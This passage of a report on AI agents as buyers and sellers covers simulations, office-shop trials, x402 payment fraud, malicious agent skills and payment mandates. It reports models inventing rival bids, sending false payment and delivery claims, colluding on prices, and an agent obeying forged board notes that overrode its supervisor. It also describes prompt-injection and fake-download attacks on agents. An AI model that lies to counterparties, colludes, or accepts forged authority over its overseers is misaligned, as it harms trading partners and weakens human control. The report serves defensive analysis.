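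Training a model to resist scams without making it dishonest seems difficult. Later models that did well in these simulations also deceived their suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from other suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). A principal could be liable for such lies, even if it likes the lower prices.

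### False messages between rival businesses

In another version of the simulation, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing businesses at the same location. They can email one another and trade money and products, so a competitor may also be a supplier or a customer. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 of these emails from 20 simulated years with 13 models. The agents had instructions to run the business profitably, with no mention of honesty or deception.

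In the study, 12.6% of the emails contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to coordinate prices. An AI judge classified each email, and a program compared the emails' factual claims with the simulator's records. Judges from two other model families produced similar rates, 11.5% and 10.4%. About 65% of the problem emails contained false factual claims, and about 21% involved price collusion. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, but some models sent only a few dozen emails.

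Most of the false claims were about things the sender said it had already done. There were 137 about payments and 70 about product deliveries. A buyer relies on such statements when it closes an order after reading that the goods are on their way.

The agents may not have been lying on purpose. Li and colleagues had a second AI judge read summaries of the agents' reasoning, and it found no clear intent to deceive in any of the 131 emails with false factual claims. The summaries leave out much of the reasoning, so this result can't rule out intent. Carelessness was common. The sender could have checked every false payment claim against its bank record, and in 73% of cases it had looked at that record within the previous simulated day. Deliveries were harder to confirm because the agents had no list of past transfers.

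An honest mistake about a delivery affects a buyer the same way a lie does, and the buyer can catch either by checking its own stock. Promises also need checking. When agents promised in unproblematic emails to transfer money or goods, they did so only 31.5% of the time. They kept more of their promises in the problem emails, 56.9%, perhaps because many of these were part of a deal the sender wanted.

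An agent was more likely to send a problem email if it had recently received one from the same counterparty. The odds were 1.65 times as high, so a 12% chance would rise to about 18%. Agents that were low on stock also sent more problem emails, but this result weakened when the other judges classified the emails. Problem emails became less common over the year, contrary to the researchers' expectations. A buyer may therefore need to be most careful with new trading partners, although the study can't establish why the rate fell.

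### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let agents run small shops with real customers and real money. In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It decided what to stock, set prices and used a chat channel to talk to customers, who were Anthropic employees.

Anthropic reports that customers quickly found they could persuade Claudius to hand out discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted, and give away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Claudius also bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

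The agent made some mistakes without being manipulated. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that it could have bought online for $15. For a while, it also told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business did much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare while the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius now had software to track customers, suppliers and orders. It could always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment from a customer before placing an order.

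### A supervising agent and fixed procedures

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. Those figures alone suggest that supervision was very effective.

But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The shop may have been giving away money in a different form, and because Anthropic published changes instead of amounts, it isn't clear whether it gave away less in total. Anthropic concluded that Seymour Cash hadn't helped much and might have made things worse.

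The supervisor and the agent it oversaw ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many weaknesses. They sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". The supervisor's second opinion added hardly any new information. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign until a person told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

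Fixed procedures worked better. In the first phase, Claudius often answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most and compares it to how checklists preserve an organisation's experience.

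A procedure like this may work because it makes the agent collect evidence from outside the conversation, whereas the supervising agent mostly judged requests that Claudius had already discussed with a persuasive customer. This explanation is only plausible, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months and didn't test each change separately. Employees also tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have improved its results even without the changes.

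### The Wall Street Journal's office shop

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the shop in their newsroom. According to Futurism, one agent again ran the shop and another acted as chief executive, with a starting balance of $1,000. Nearly 70 journalists took part, and they twice persuaded Claudius to cut all its prices to zero, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). They first convinced it to embrace its "communist roots", and later showed it forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the supervising agent's authority.

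They also got it to buy a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, which it then gave away. By the end, the shop had lost more than $1,000.

As the forged notes showed, a supervisor can't control an agent that lets a customer decide whether the supervisor is in charge. Something similar had happened in Anthropic's office, where an employee claimed without evidence that colleagues had voted for a certain name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected to the job. Better judgment by the agent would help, but keeping approval rights in software that it can't change would be safer, because no document in the chat could then suspend them.

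These journalists were trying to break the system, so it would be wrong to treat their success rate as typical of an office shop. But if anyone can contact a buyer agent, it is reasonable to expect determined attackers.

### Customers were the manipulators, not suppliers

In all these real shops, the known manipulation came from customers, not from suppliers selling bad goods or failing to deliver. Some of it still affected purchasing. Customers persuaded the agent to order things the business shouldn't have bought, and in the second phase some employees tried to get gold bars from it below market value.

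The Anthropic trials could show little about suppliers of that kind. In the first phase, Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and the agent's email tool couldn't reach anyone else. In the second phase, Claudius could research real suppliers online, but it had no payment interface, so it always had to check with a person before buying. Any fraudulent supplier would have had to deceive that person too. This precaution was sensible, but because of it, the improvement in profits doesn't show that Claudius could have been trusted to pay suppliers alone.

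Andon Labs has run more shops of this kind. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales. The agents choose the suppliers, products and prices, though Andon Labs' staff may help with ordering when an agent asks. An agent with real money can evidently keep a small business stocked, but most of its suppliers are probably ordinary shops with no interest in deceiving it.

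In a later experiment, Project Deal, Anthropic had AI agents negotiate, buy and sell for real people in an internal marketplace that PYMNTS compares to Craigslist, the classified-ads site. This is closer to a market of buyer and seller agents than a shop where one agent deals with human customers. But buyers inside one company can easily find out who sold them something bad, so sellers there have much more to lose from a false listing than anonymous sellers on the internet.

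## Records from live services that agents pay for

Agents can already pay anonymous sellers on the internet through x402. These payments leave public records, which researchers have used to estimate how much agents buy. The records are much less useful for estimating how often sellers cheat.

### How an x402 payment works

Suppose the market research firm's agent uses x402 to buy one appliance record for two cents. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe the usual sequence:

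1. The agent asks the seller's server for the record.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price, the currency, the payment network and the address to pay.
3. The agent's software signs an authorisation to move two cents from its wallet to that address. The authorisation soon expires and works only once. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
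4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks the signature and the wallet's balance.
5. The server prepares the record and asks the facilitator to settle the payment, which means carrying out the transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. The facilitator pays the network's fee.
6. Once the facilitator confirms the transfer, the server sends the record.

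The buyer's main risk comes between the last two steps, because payment happens before the data arrives. The server could then crash, return an error or send invented data. Some servers deliver the data before they settle the payment, which shifts the risk to the seller, but a buyer can't count on this.

Buyers can dispute a card charge, but not an x402 payment. According to Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that created x402, payments are irreversible, and a buyer gets a refund only if the seller sends the money back. Payments go straight to the seller's address, so the facilitator can't withhold the money during a dispute. A future version could add escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the payment until certain conditions are met. x402station's *x402-signals v0.2.0* (2026) points out that the protocol doesn't currently define what an agent should do if delivery fails after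 settlement.

A lost reply can also lead an agent to pay twice. The server normally confirms the payment in the same message that delivers the product, according to Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC. If that message never arrives, the agent may not know whether it has paid. Resending the same authorisation is safe because it can move the money only once, but signing a new one could cause a second charge.

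Proving what the agent bought is difficult too. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the signature covers the amount and the payee but not the product. An agent with a complaint can use the ledger to prove that it paid the seller two cents, but it needs its own copy of the request and the offer to show what it bought.

A single failed call at this price hardly matters. The loss depends on how many calls the agent makes before it detects the failure, so an agent that pays for all 5,000 records before opening any of them risks the full $100.

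### Security flaws and who loses from them

Most of the known flaws in x402 hurt sellers and facilitators. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of x402 transactions, and each one broke at least one of eight security rules. They found 31 new vulnerabilities. The most common problems let customers get services for free or run up the facilitator's network fees. The affected companies acknowledged the findings and adopted fixes.

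Buyers can also lose money. In May 2026, another group of security researchers showed that an outsider who sees a signed authorisation can cause a buyer to pay without receiving the service. The seller receives the money, but its server treats the payment as failed and refuses to deliver. The outsider gains nothing directly. The researchers used a test network and test money, so their work shows that this failure is possible but not how often it happens.

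The same researchers studied biased discovery, in which a seller manipulates the list of services an agent finds. They added invented sellers to a copy of a public x402 catalogue and had three models choose from shortlists of up to ten services. A single seller with a carefully written listing won about 70% of the choices. In a separate test, a seller with one realistic listing won 27.5%, and a seller with five won 60.2%. If all ten listings in a shortlist were equally attractive, a seller with five of them would win half the choices by chance, so much of the gain from extra listings probably came from taking up more of the shortlist. The tests involved no real purchases.

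| Failure | Who loses | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Biased discovery | Buyer | The registry checks listings and limits duplicates |
| Payment without service | Buyer | The authorisation names the only facilitator that may collect it |
| Service without payment | Seller | The server waits for settlement before it delivers |
| One payment used for several deliveries | Seller | The server records each payment and the product it was for |
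| Paid content stored where others can read it | Seller | The server marks the content as private |
| Inflated fees or theft from a facilitator | Facilitator | The facilitator caps its fees and carries out only plain transfers |

None of these remedies would stop a seller that takes the money and sends nothing. The May study excluded fully dishonest sellers, and Wang and colleagues excluded seller behavior beyond the payment.

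### How much of the trade is artificial

Some of the researchers who found that x402 signatures don't cover the product later measured how people use the protocol. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026 on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments. These payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. A rougher count for Solana, another blockchain, came to 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million.

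The ledger doesn't label x402 payments, so Ling and colleagues counted USDC transfers on Base that used a signed authorisation and went through one of 30 known facilitators. Without the facilitator condition, the total would have been $772 million. If they had counted every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted such a payment, the total would have been $42.3 billion, nearly all of it unrelated to x402.

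Ling and colleagues then looked for artificial trading, in which someone moves money between their own wallets, making a service look busy. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or a suspicious pattern in their addresses, and checked whether each payment left the group. Investigators often look for identical amounts, regular timing and large numbers of small payments, but the study did not rely on these signs because an honest agent that buys data at a fixed price produces all of them.

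| Category | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and payee are in the same group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The payee is outside any group linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which received $415,765 and returned 98% of it to the original funder.

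Internal payments aren't necessarily deceptive, since a company that manages wallets for many customers might record real purchases this way. But public x402 indexes rank services by completed transactions, and facilitators pay the network fees, so there are reasons to inflate the numbers. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to only about $356,000. On January 1, 2026, the largest facilitator began charging for each settlement, and the daily count fell by about 684,000. Several large operators also wound down their activity that month, so it's unclear how much of the longer decline the charge caused.

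The number of payments was also a poor guide to the number of customers. The number of wallets that paid each month fell from 175,234 in October to 14,581 in January, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832.

Ling and colleagues conclude that genuine independent trade was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million over the 280 days. The upper figure includes all trade they couldn't prove fictitious. The lower figure includes only unattributed payments to services in Coinbase's public catalogue, so it leaves out honest services that aren't listed there. The true value could still be below the lower figure, because sellers could have paid themselves from wallets that the researchers failed to link to them.

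They tried to narrow this range by having seven people label 500 wallets as genuine, artificial or unclear. Models trained on the clear cases then classified 88% of the unattributed payers as artificial. This is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because a real agent and a script that trades with itself can look the same to the labellers.

### Which payers were agents

A genuine payment between strangers may not involve an AI agent. Payments from a simple script that calls a paid service every hour look the same on the ledger as payments from an agent that compared ten services before choosing one.

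The timing of payments also doesn't show whether the payer is an agent or a person. Ling and colleagues scored each frequent payer's daily rhythm, with zero meaning activity spread evenly around the clock. The median was 0.79 for payers of catalogue services with no known operator and 0.08 for payers in the fictitious category. The first group's rhythm suggests that people's daily routines drive the purchases, but it would look the same whether people clicked a button to pay or gave tasks to agents that paid.

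In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to estimate agents' share of x402 payments. Hodge started with $52.7 million in payments made on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This left $25.62 million.

Hodge then applied two tests for agents. The permissive test counted a payer as an agent if its payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required that this pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Agents' share of the $25.62 million was 7.5% (about $1.9 million) under the permissive test and 0.6% (about $150,000) under the strict one. For comparison, Stripe recorded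 $20 million in agent orders over one holiday weekend.

The true share could be outside this range. The market research firm's agent would fail both tests if it bought every record for two cents, because its payments wouldn't vary. Hodge acknowledges that many real agents may use one service repeatedly and that the tests would treat them as scripts. A script that pays varying amounts to several sellers could pass as an agent.

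The $25.62 million probably still includes some artificial trade. An operator that pays itself from 337 wallets appears to have far more than ten buyers, so it could pass Hodge's screens. Ling and colleagues' method detects such groups, but it isn't designed to identify agents.

### Why public totals disagree

Estimates of x402's size vary partly because they cover different periods and blockchains, but they differ even for the same 30 days. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, compares a widely reported $24 million with about $3 million in the blockchain data and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wallets that traded with themselves or passed money in circles. Levine works for a16z crypto, which invests in the industry and so has no obvious interest in a low estimate.

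| Estimate | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Figure from x402's website, cited by Levine | 30 days | $24 million |
| Blockchain data, cited by Levine | Same 30 days | $3 million |
| The same data without apparent self-trading | Same 30 days | $1.6 million |
| Ling and colleagues, all payments on Base | 280 days | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues, not provably fictitious | 280 days | $20.3 million |
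| Hodge, all payments on three blockchains | From May 2025 | $52.7 million |
| Hodge, after three screens | From May 2025 | $25.6 million |
| Hodge, likely agents | From May 2025 | $0.15–1.9 million |

Some sources also still cite old totals. In July 2026, the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) put x402's volume over a "recent 30-day period" at 75 million transactions and $24 million. Ling and colleagues counted only 25 million payments on Base from January to late June. OpenZeppelin's figures probably date from the peak in late 2025, when Base alone handled 64 million payments in one month.

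Transaction counts are therefore a poor measure of how much agents buy. Hodge estimates agents' spending through x402 in 2026 at roughly $5,000–11,000 a month. Even ten times that amount would be tiny.

### Endpoints that ask for $1,000 or more

Some sellers list prices that no sensible buyer would pay. x402station's *x402 grew 2.4× in 60 days. Its honeypot zone grew 5×* (2026) reports a scan of 49,314 endpoints, the web addresses where software can request a service. About 96% cost ten cents or less per call, but 74 cost $1,000 or more. Ten of those, all from one provider, cost $500,000 each.

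x402station calls the expensive endpoints honeypots, meaning traps. Its title gives the impression that they multiplied, but their number actually fell from 161 in an earlier scan to 74. The sum of their prices grew fivefold, from $4.5 million to $23.2 million, and a few extreme listings can account for that.

A high listed price doesn't prove fraud. It might be a placeholder, a joke, a way to discourage customers without removing a service, or a mistake in units. Payment software records USDC in millionths of a dollar, so a tenth of a cent appears as 1,000 and 50 cents as 500,000. A seller who entered those numbers as dollars would list prices like the ones in the scan.

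A listed price also doesn't prove a sale. x402station requested prices but didn't buy anything, and it gives no example of an agent that paid $1,000. A transfer larger than the wallet's balance fails, so an agent with $200 would lose nothing to one of the $500,000 endpoints, although x402station warns that signing such a payment would empty the wallet. An agent with $2,000 could lose half of it to a $1,000 endpoint, which a spending cap on each payment would prevent.

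The company also has a product to sell. It charges agents a tenth of a cent to check whether an endpoint looks dangerous, and it charges service operators $1 for a 30-day certificate. The article lists what the product would refuse to pay for, but doesn't give the number of payments it has stopped.

Duplicate listings and dead services are the more common problem for buyers. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for Base in Coinbase's catalogue, but only 811 distinct payment addresses. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had together earned about $2,234. Of the 811 addresses, 624 had received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, only 474 still replied with a request for payment.

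### Malicious skills and false download counts

A free tool can cost a buyer far more than an overpriced one if it gets access to the buyer's accounts. OpenClaw is an AI agent that can install skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code for tasks such as managing a calendar. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry. Once installed, a skill can often use the agent's access to files, passwords and accounts.

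Security companies found malicious skills on ClawHub soon after it opened. According to a summary by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, Bitdefender classed about 17% of the skills it analysed as malicious, and Koi Security documented 341 malicious skills. ClawHub then began to scan skills automatically, but between February and May 2026 Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. ClawHub removed them after Unit 42 reported them.

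Three of the five delivered malicious software. The other two tried to profit from the agent's advice or money, and are closer to the problems of a buyer agent:

- One skill offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges, but told the agent to use links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list of about 60 products at any time after installation.
- Another told agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator could buy the token at the lowest price before the agents received any, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

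The commission scheme resembles a kickback, except that the payment goes to whoever wrote the agent's instructions. Malware scanners could easily miss it, because sending someone to a bank's website isn't harmful in itself. Unit 42 doesn't say how many users installed these skills, whether people or agents chose them, or how much anyone lost.

*Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, gives better evidence about who was misled by an inflated download count. It describes a flaw that let anyone raise a skill's download count on ClawHub without limit. Silverfort's researchers published a skill for managing email and calendars that secretly sent them the user's name and network domain, then added more than 20,000 false downloads. The skill rose to first place in its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities. ClawHub fixed the flaw within a day of Silverfort's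 report in March 2026.

Silverfort describes the people who found and installed the skill as users, so humans probably chose most of the installations. It didn't measure how many agents installed the skill on their own. The 3,900 runs may overstate the number of victims, since one installation can run many times. In a separate test, the researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the malicious skill and explained that this skill had the highest score, which ClawHub calculated partly from downloads. This shows that an agent can make the same mistake as a human user, but it is only one test.

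The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had run a similar experiment in February. According to the blog ClawSouls, O'Reilly used fake downloads to make a skill with a hidden backdoor the most downloaded on ClawHub, and developers in seven countries ran it. In that account, too, people rather than agents chose the skill.

An agent has more reason to trust a registry's download count than a seller's own claim to be popular, so a false count is especially dangerous. Counts of paid transactions can also be faked. The x402 records show that a seller can pay itself millions of times and get nearly all the money back. An agent should therefore give little weight to sales figures unless the registry has checked that the buyers are independent.

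### Missing evidence of delivery and losses

Nobody has counted how many agents have paid for a service and received nothing. The blockchain shows that a seller received a payment, but not whether it delivered the service. Counting refunds wouldn't reveal the failures, because a refund looks like any other transfer and a dishonest seller wouldn't send one. x402station has proposed a standard format for services to publish the status of deliveries and refunds, but the sellers would write those records themselves.

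Researchers could buy once from each of the 474 websites that still asked for payment, which would cost less than $50 in total if none charged more than ten cents. The purchases would give the first estimate of how often live sellers take the money and return nothing. Finding out how often sellers return false data would take longer.

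## Payment limits, signed authorisations and liability for bad purchases

A principal can limit in advance how much a dishonest seller could take, even though nobody knows how often sellers cheat agents. Several controls apply at the point of payment, so they can still work after a false listing has fooled the agent.

| Control | Stops | Limits | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each purchase | Any single bill above the cap | The loss from one false claim, planted instruction or failed delivery | Repeated bad purchases below the cap |
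| Cap per day or month | Spending above the total | The combined loss in that period | Every bad purchase that fits within the total |
| List of approved sellers | Payments to strangers and to impostors' accounts | The gain from duplicate listings | Lies, overcharging and non-delivery by an approved seller |
| Payment credential for one seller | Use of the credential anywhere else | Overcharging, if the credential has a maximum amount | A bad choice of seller |
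| Human confirmation | Orders that look wrong to the person | Planted instructions | Defects that the order doesn't reveal |
| Delayed settlement | Payment for failures that the buyer finds in time | A seller's reward for non-delivery | Defects that appear later |
| Refund | Nothing in advance | The loss after the buyer detects a problem | Undetected defects and harm from using bad data |

None of these controls does much to stop sellers from persuading agents with true information. An agent that pays $15 too much for headphones because of a true bestseller claim will usually stay within its spending cap and buy from a legitimate shop.

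### Caps on spending

A cap works best when it is close to the expected price. Fireblocks, which provides digital wallets to companies, suggests capping each payment an agent makes through x402 at about $1, and also capping its total spending per hour or day. The market research firm's agent expects to pay two cents a record, so a seller could charge it 50 times that price without exceeding the $1 cap. Without the second cap, the agent could lose its whole $200 budget in 200 payments of $1 each.

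If a $50 daily allowance resets at midnight, an agent can spend $100 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. A rolling 24-hour limit prevents this. Under either method, a fraudulent seller that uses up the allowance also keeps the agent from buying what its principal needs.

The agent must not be able to change its own spending cap. In Fireblocks' design, the agent never holds the wallet's key. It asks a separate service to sign each payment, and that service applies the caps, so they still work if an attacker takes over the agent with a planted instruction. Fireblocks also recommends a dedicated wallet with a small balance, and a second person's approval for any change to the rules. Forged board notes, like the ones that fooled the agent in the Wall Street Journal's shop, would have no effect on such a cap.

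### Approved sellers and single-merchant credentials

A list of approved sellers needs to include their payment details. A list of names wouldn't have stopped Rimasauskas, whose company had the same name as the real supplier. Fireblocks lets a principal restrict both the websites an agent may pay and the addresses that may receive money. The address restriction matters because an intruder who takes over an approved website could replace the payment address.

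Fireblocks' software can also check a signature on the payment instructions. The signature covers the price and the payee but, by design, not the product's web address. It can therefore show that nobody altered the payment instructions on the way to the agent, but not that the product is any good.

Approved lists are practical for a company with a few dozen suppliers, but they would rule out most of the sellers in a large tool registry. A principal could let its agent spend up to $1 on a trial with each unlisted seller, but it would also need a cap on total trial spending, because a seller using 50 names could otherwise collect $50.

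A single-merchant credential replaces a card number and works with only one seller. An agent with an ordinary card number can pay anyone up to the card's limit, and so can a thief who copies the number. A credential that works only at one data shop, for up to $100, until tomorrow, is of very little use to a thief. But the agent chooses the shop before it requests the credential, so if a listing tricks it into choosing the wrong seller, the credential will be valid for that seller.

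### An exact amount or a ceiling

Fireblocks describes two ways to authorise an x402 payment. With "exact", the seller can collect only the stated amount. With "upto", the agent signs a maximum amount, and the payment system determines the charge at settlement. "Upto" suits services whose cost depends on usage, but it gives the seller discretion over the charge up to that maximum. Fireblocks recommends "exact" unless the price has to vary.

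Suppose the firm's agent should owe $100 for 5,000 records but signs a ceiling of $150 in case it needs more. If the seller double-counts the records and bills $200, it can collect $150, an overcharge of $50. If the agent had authorised exactly $100, the seller could not have collected more, though it could still have sent a useless file.

Smaller exact payments reduce that risk as well. The agent could buy ten batches of 500 records for $10 each and check each batch before paying for the next. A seller that sends nothing, or sends nine good batches and one bad one, would gain only $10 dishonestly. It could gain more if the agent's checks missed defects in earlier batches.

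### Human confirmation

A person who sees the order before payment can catch a strange seller, an unexpected product or an absurd price, but usually can't tell whether a data file is three months old. An order summary that repeats the seller's claim of daily updates may even make the purchase look safer than it is.

The value of a confirmation step depends heavily on how the software obtains the confirmation. One option in Fireblocks' software shows the agent a preview of the payment and refuses to sign until the agent calls the tool again with "confirmed=true". This helps if the agent shows the preview to a person, but an unattended agent could presumably make the second call without asking anyone. Fireblocks' stronger option sends a request to an approver's phone, and its signing service blocks the payment until that person agrees.

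Companies usually ask for confirmation only for payments above a threshold, because frequent requests would defeat the purpose of an autonomous buyer and teach people to approve without reading. A seller who knows the threshold is $100 can split a $950 bill into ten payments of $95, so the threshold should apply to the total paid to a seller over some period.

Most consumers still seem to want to be involved when an agent buys something for them. According to Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent & control*, only one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

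### Delayed settlement and refunds

Delaying payment lets a buyer inspect the goods before the seller receives all the money. A third party can hold the funds, or the buyer can release them in stages. Visa's *AI agents and security* mentions an agent that releases money to a subcontractor after each milestone.

Holding payment for 24 hours only helps if the firm tests the file within that time. The firm also needs a test that can find the defect, and a small sample can easily miss a few false prices. The delay also hurts honest sellers, because they wait for their money and some buyers will invent complaints.

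Refunds come later still, and x402 has no way to force one. Even a full refund doesn't cover the harm from using a bad product. If the firm sells a report based on invented prices, the report will still be wrong after the firm gets its $100 back.

### One purchase under AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let an agent prove what its principal has authorised. The current version, 0.2, has two kinds of mandate: a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Either can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving a particular one. FARIGATE, whose software checks these mandates, warns that version 0.1 used a different set, so older descriptions of AP2 are out of date.

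AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of limited-edition sneakers. The shopper allows the agent to spend up to $200 at one shop, and the agent finds the sneakers there for $199.

| Mandate | Field | In the sample purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Type and version | An open checkout mandate, version 1 |
| Open checkout | Line items | One pair of a specified shoe, in women's size 9 |
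| Open checkout | Allowed merchants | "Demo Merchant" |
| Open payment | Type and version | An open payment mandate, version 1 |
| Open payment | Amount range | $0 to $200 |
| Open payment | Allowed payees | "Demo Merchant" |
| Open payment | Reference | A code that ties it to the open checkout mandate |
| Both open mandates | Agent's key | Only the holder of this key can use the mandate |
| Both open mandates | Creation and expiry | One hour apart |
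| Closed checkout | Checkout | The merchant's signed offer, with the order number, item, quantity, $199 price, shipping and 30-day returns |
| Closed checkout | Checkout hash | A code computed from the offer, which changes if anyone edits it |
| Closed payment | Transaction ID | The same code, so the payment fits only this offer |
| Closed payment | Payee, amount and instrument | "Demo Merchant", $199, a card ending in 4242 |

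Closed mandates also have a type and version. A closed payment mandate may include a payment date, the company that initiates the payment, information about fraud risk, and its creation and expiry times. Open payment mandates can also restrict the card or account, the payment company and the date, or allow repeat purchases within a total budget.

The purchase takes place in five steps:

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates. The shopper reads them on a screen that ordinary software controls, without a language model, then approves them and leaves.
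2. The agent finds the sneakers, and the shop sends a signed offer for $199.
3. The agent signs the two closed mandates with its own key.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and issues a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The shop checks the checkout mandates, its payment processor checks the payment, and both return signed receipts.

A shopper who is present at checkout can approve the exact order, so open mandates are unnecessary. If the shopper is absent and the shop doubts whether its product fits the conditions, it can ask the shopper to return and confirm.

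Step 5 splits the checks between the shop and the credential provider, which is a weakness when the seller is dishonest. UCP's *AP2 mandates* explains that the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. The shop must check that its own offer contains the right item. The credential provider normally sees the payee, the amount and a code, but not the shopping list. If a planted instruction made the agent order the wrong shoes for $199, a dishonest shop could skip its check and the payment could still go through. The signed documents would show the mismatch in a later dispute.

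The $200 limit also applies to each payment, not to the total. AP2 forbids an agent from approving overlapping purchases under one mandate, but it makes rejecting them optional for payment companies. If neither the agent's software nor a payment company kept track of purchases, the agent could spend $398 on two pairs.

Units could also cause errors. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, so the sample mandate states $200 as 20,000. But another example of the same field shows a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. If a payment company read the sample mandate in dollars, it would allow a payment of $20,000.

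### What a valid signature proves

The signatures in the sneaker purchase show that the shopper accepted certain conditions, the shop made a certain offer, and the agent accepted it. They are useful evidence if the shop later claims that the price was $299. They don't show that the sneakers were genuine, that $199 was a good price, or that no better shop existed.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in a transaction as a potential attacker. Their list of threats includes an agent that a seller has manipulated into choosing a bad product. They rely on the mandate's conditions to limit the damage. In the sneaker example, the buyer could lose up to $200 if the agent can use the mandate only once.

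This security analysis is based on the protocol's design and doesn't measure how real agents behave with hostile sellers. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) analyses a similar system in which a program on a blockchain checks each mandate. Acharya also reports no experiment and accepts that an agent could still behave badly within its permitted scope.

A seller's signature can help more when the offer contains specific promises. AP2 leaves the content of the offer to other standards, and the sample offer includes the return policy but nothing about quality. If the data seller's signed offer said that no price was more than seven days old, the firm could prove that the seller had promised this. The seller can more easily change or deny a statement that appears only on the listing page.

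AP2 also allows the agent's provider to obtain the shopper's consent and sign on the shopper's behalf with the provider's own key. Payment companies then have to trust the provider's account of what the shopper approved. This arrangement works well against outside attackers but is less reassuring if the provider earns money from the seller it recommended.

The final receipts confirm that the order and the payment succeeded. Neither has a field for delivery.

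### When a limit changes during a negotiation

Suppose a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on office equipment. The agent checks this limit at nine o'clock and starts negotiating. At eleven, the finance department cuts the limit to $10,000. At noon, the agent accepts a $16,000 offer because it hasn't checked the limit again.

A cap at the payment stage would block the transfer, but by then the company may already have a contract. In many legal systems, a company is bound if it gave the seller good reason to believe that the agent had authority. The company could then owe $16,000 even though the cap blocks the payment. The agent therefore has to check its limit immediately before accepting an offer and again before paying.

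If several agents share a budget, the software has to check the balance at the right time and reserve the money in the same step. Without the reservation, two agents could each see that $10,000 is available and each accept an $8,000 offer a second later. Reserving the first $8,000 means the second agent sees only $2,000.

A signed mandate makes the problem harder because it still contains the old limit. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and that agents' software help users manage the active ones. But its rules for verifying a mandate don't explicitly require anyone to check whether the principal has since changed the limit. If a mandate lasts an hour, the agent could use the old limit for up to an hour after the principal lowers it. Acharya proposes a public register of withdrawn permissions, which would close this gap if every seller or payment company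 consulted it before accepting a mandate.

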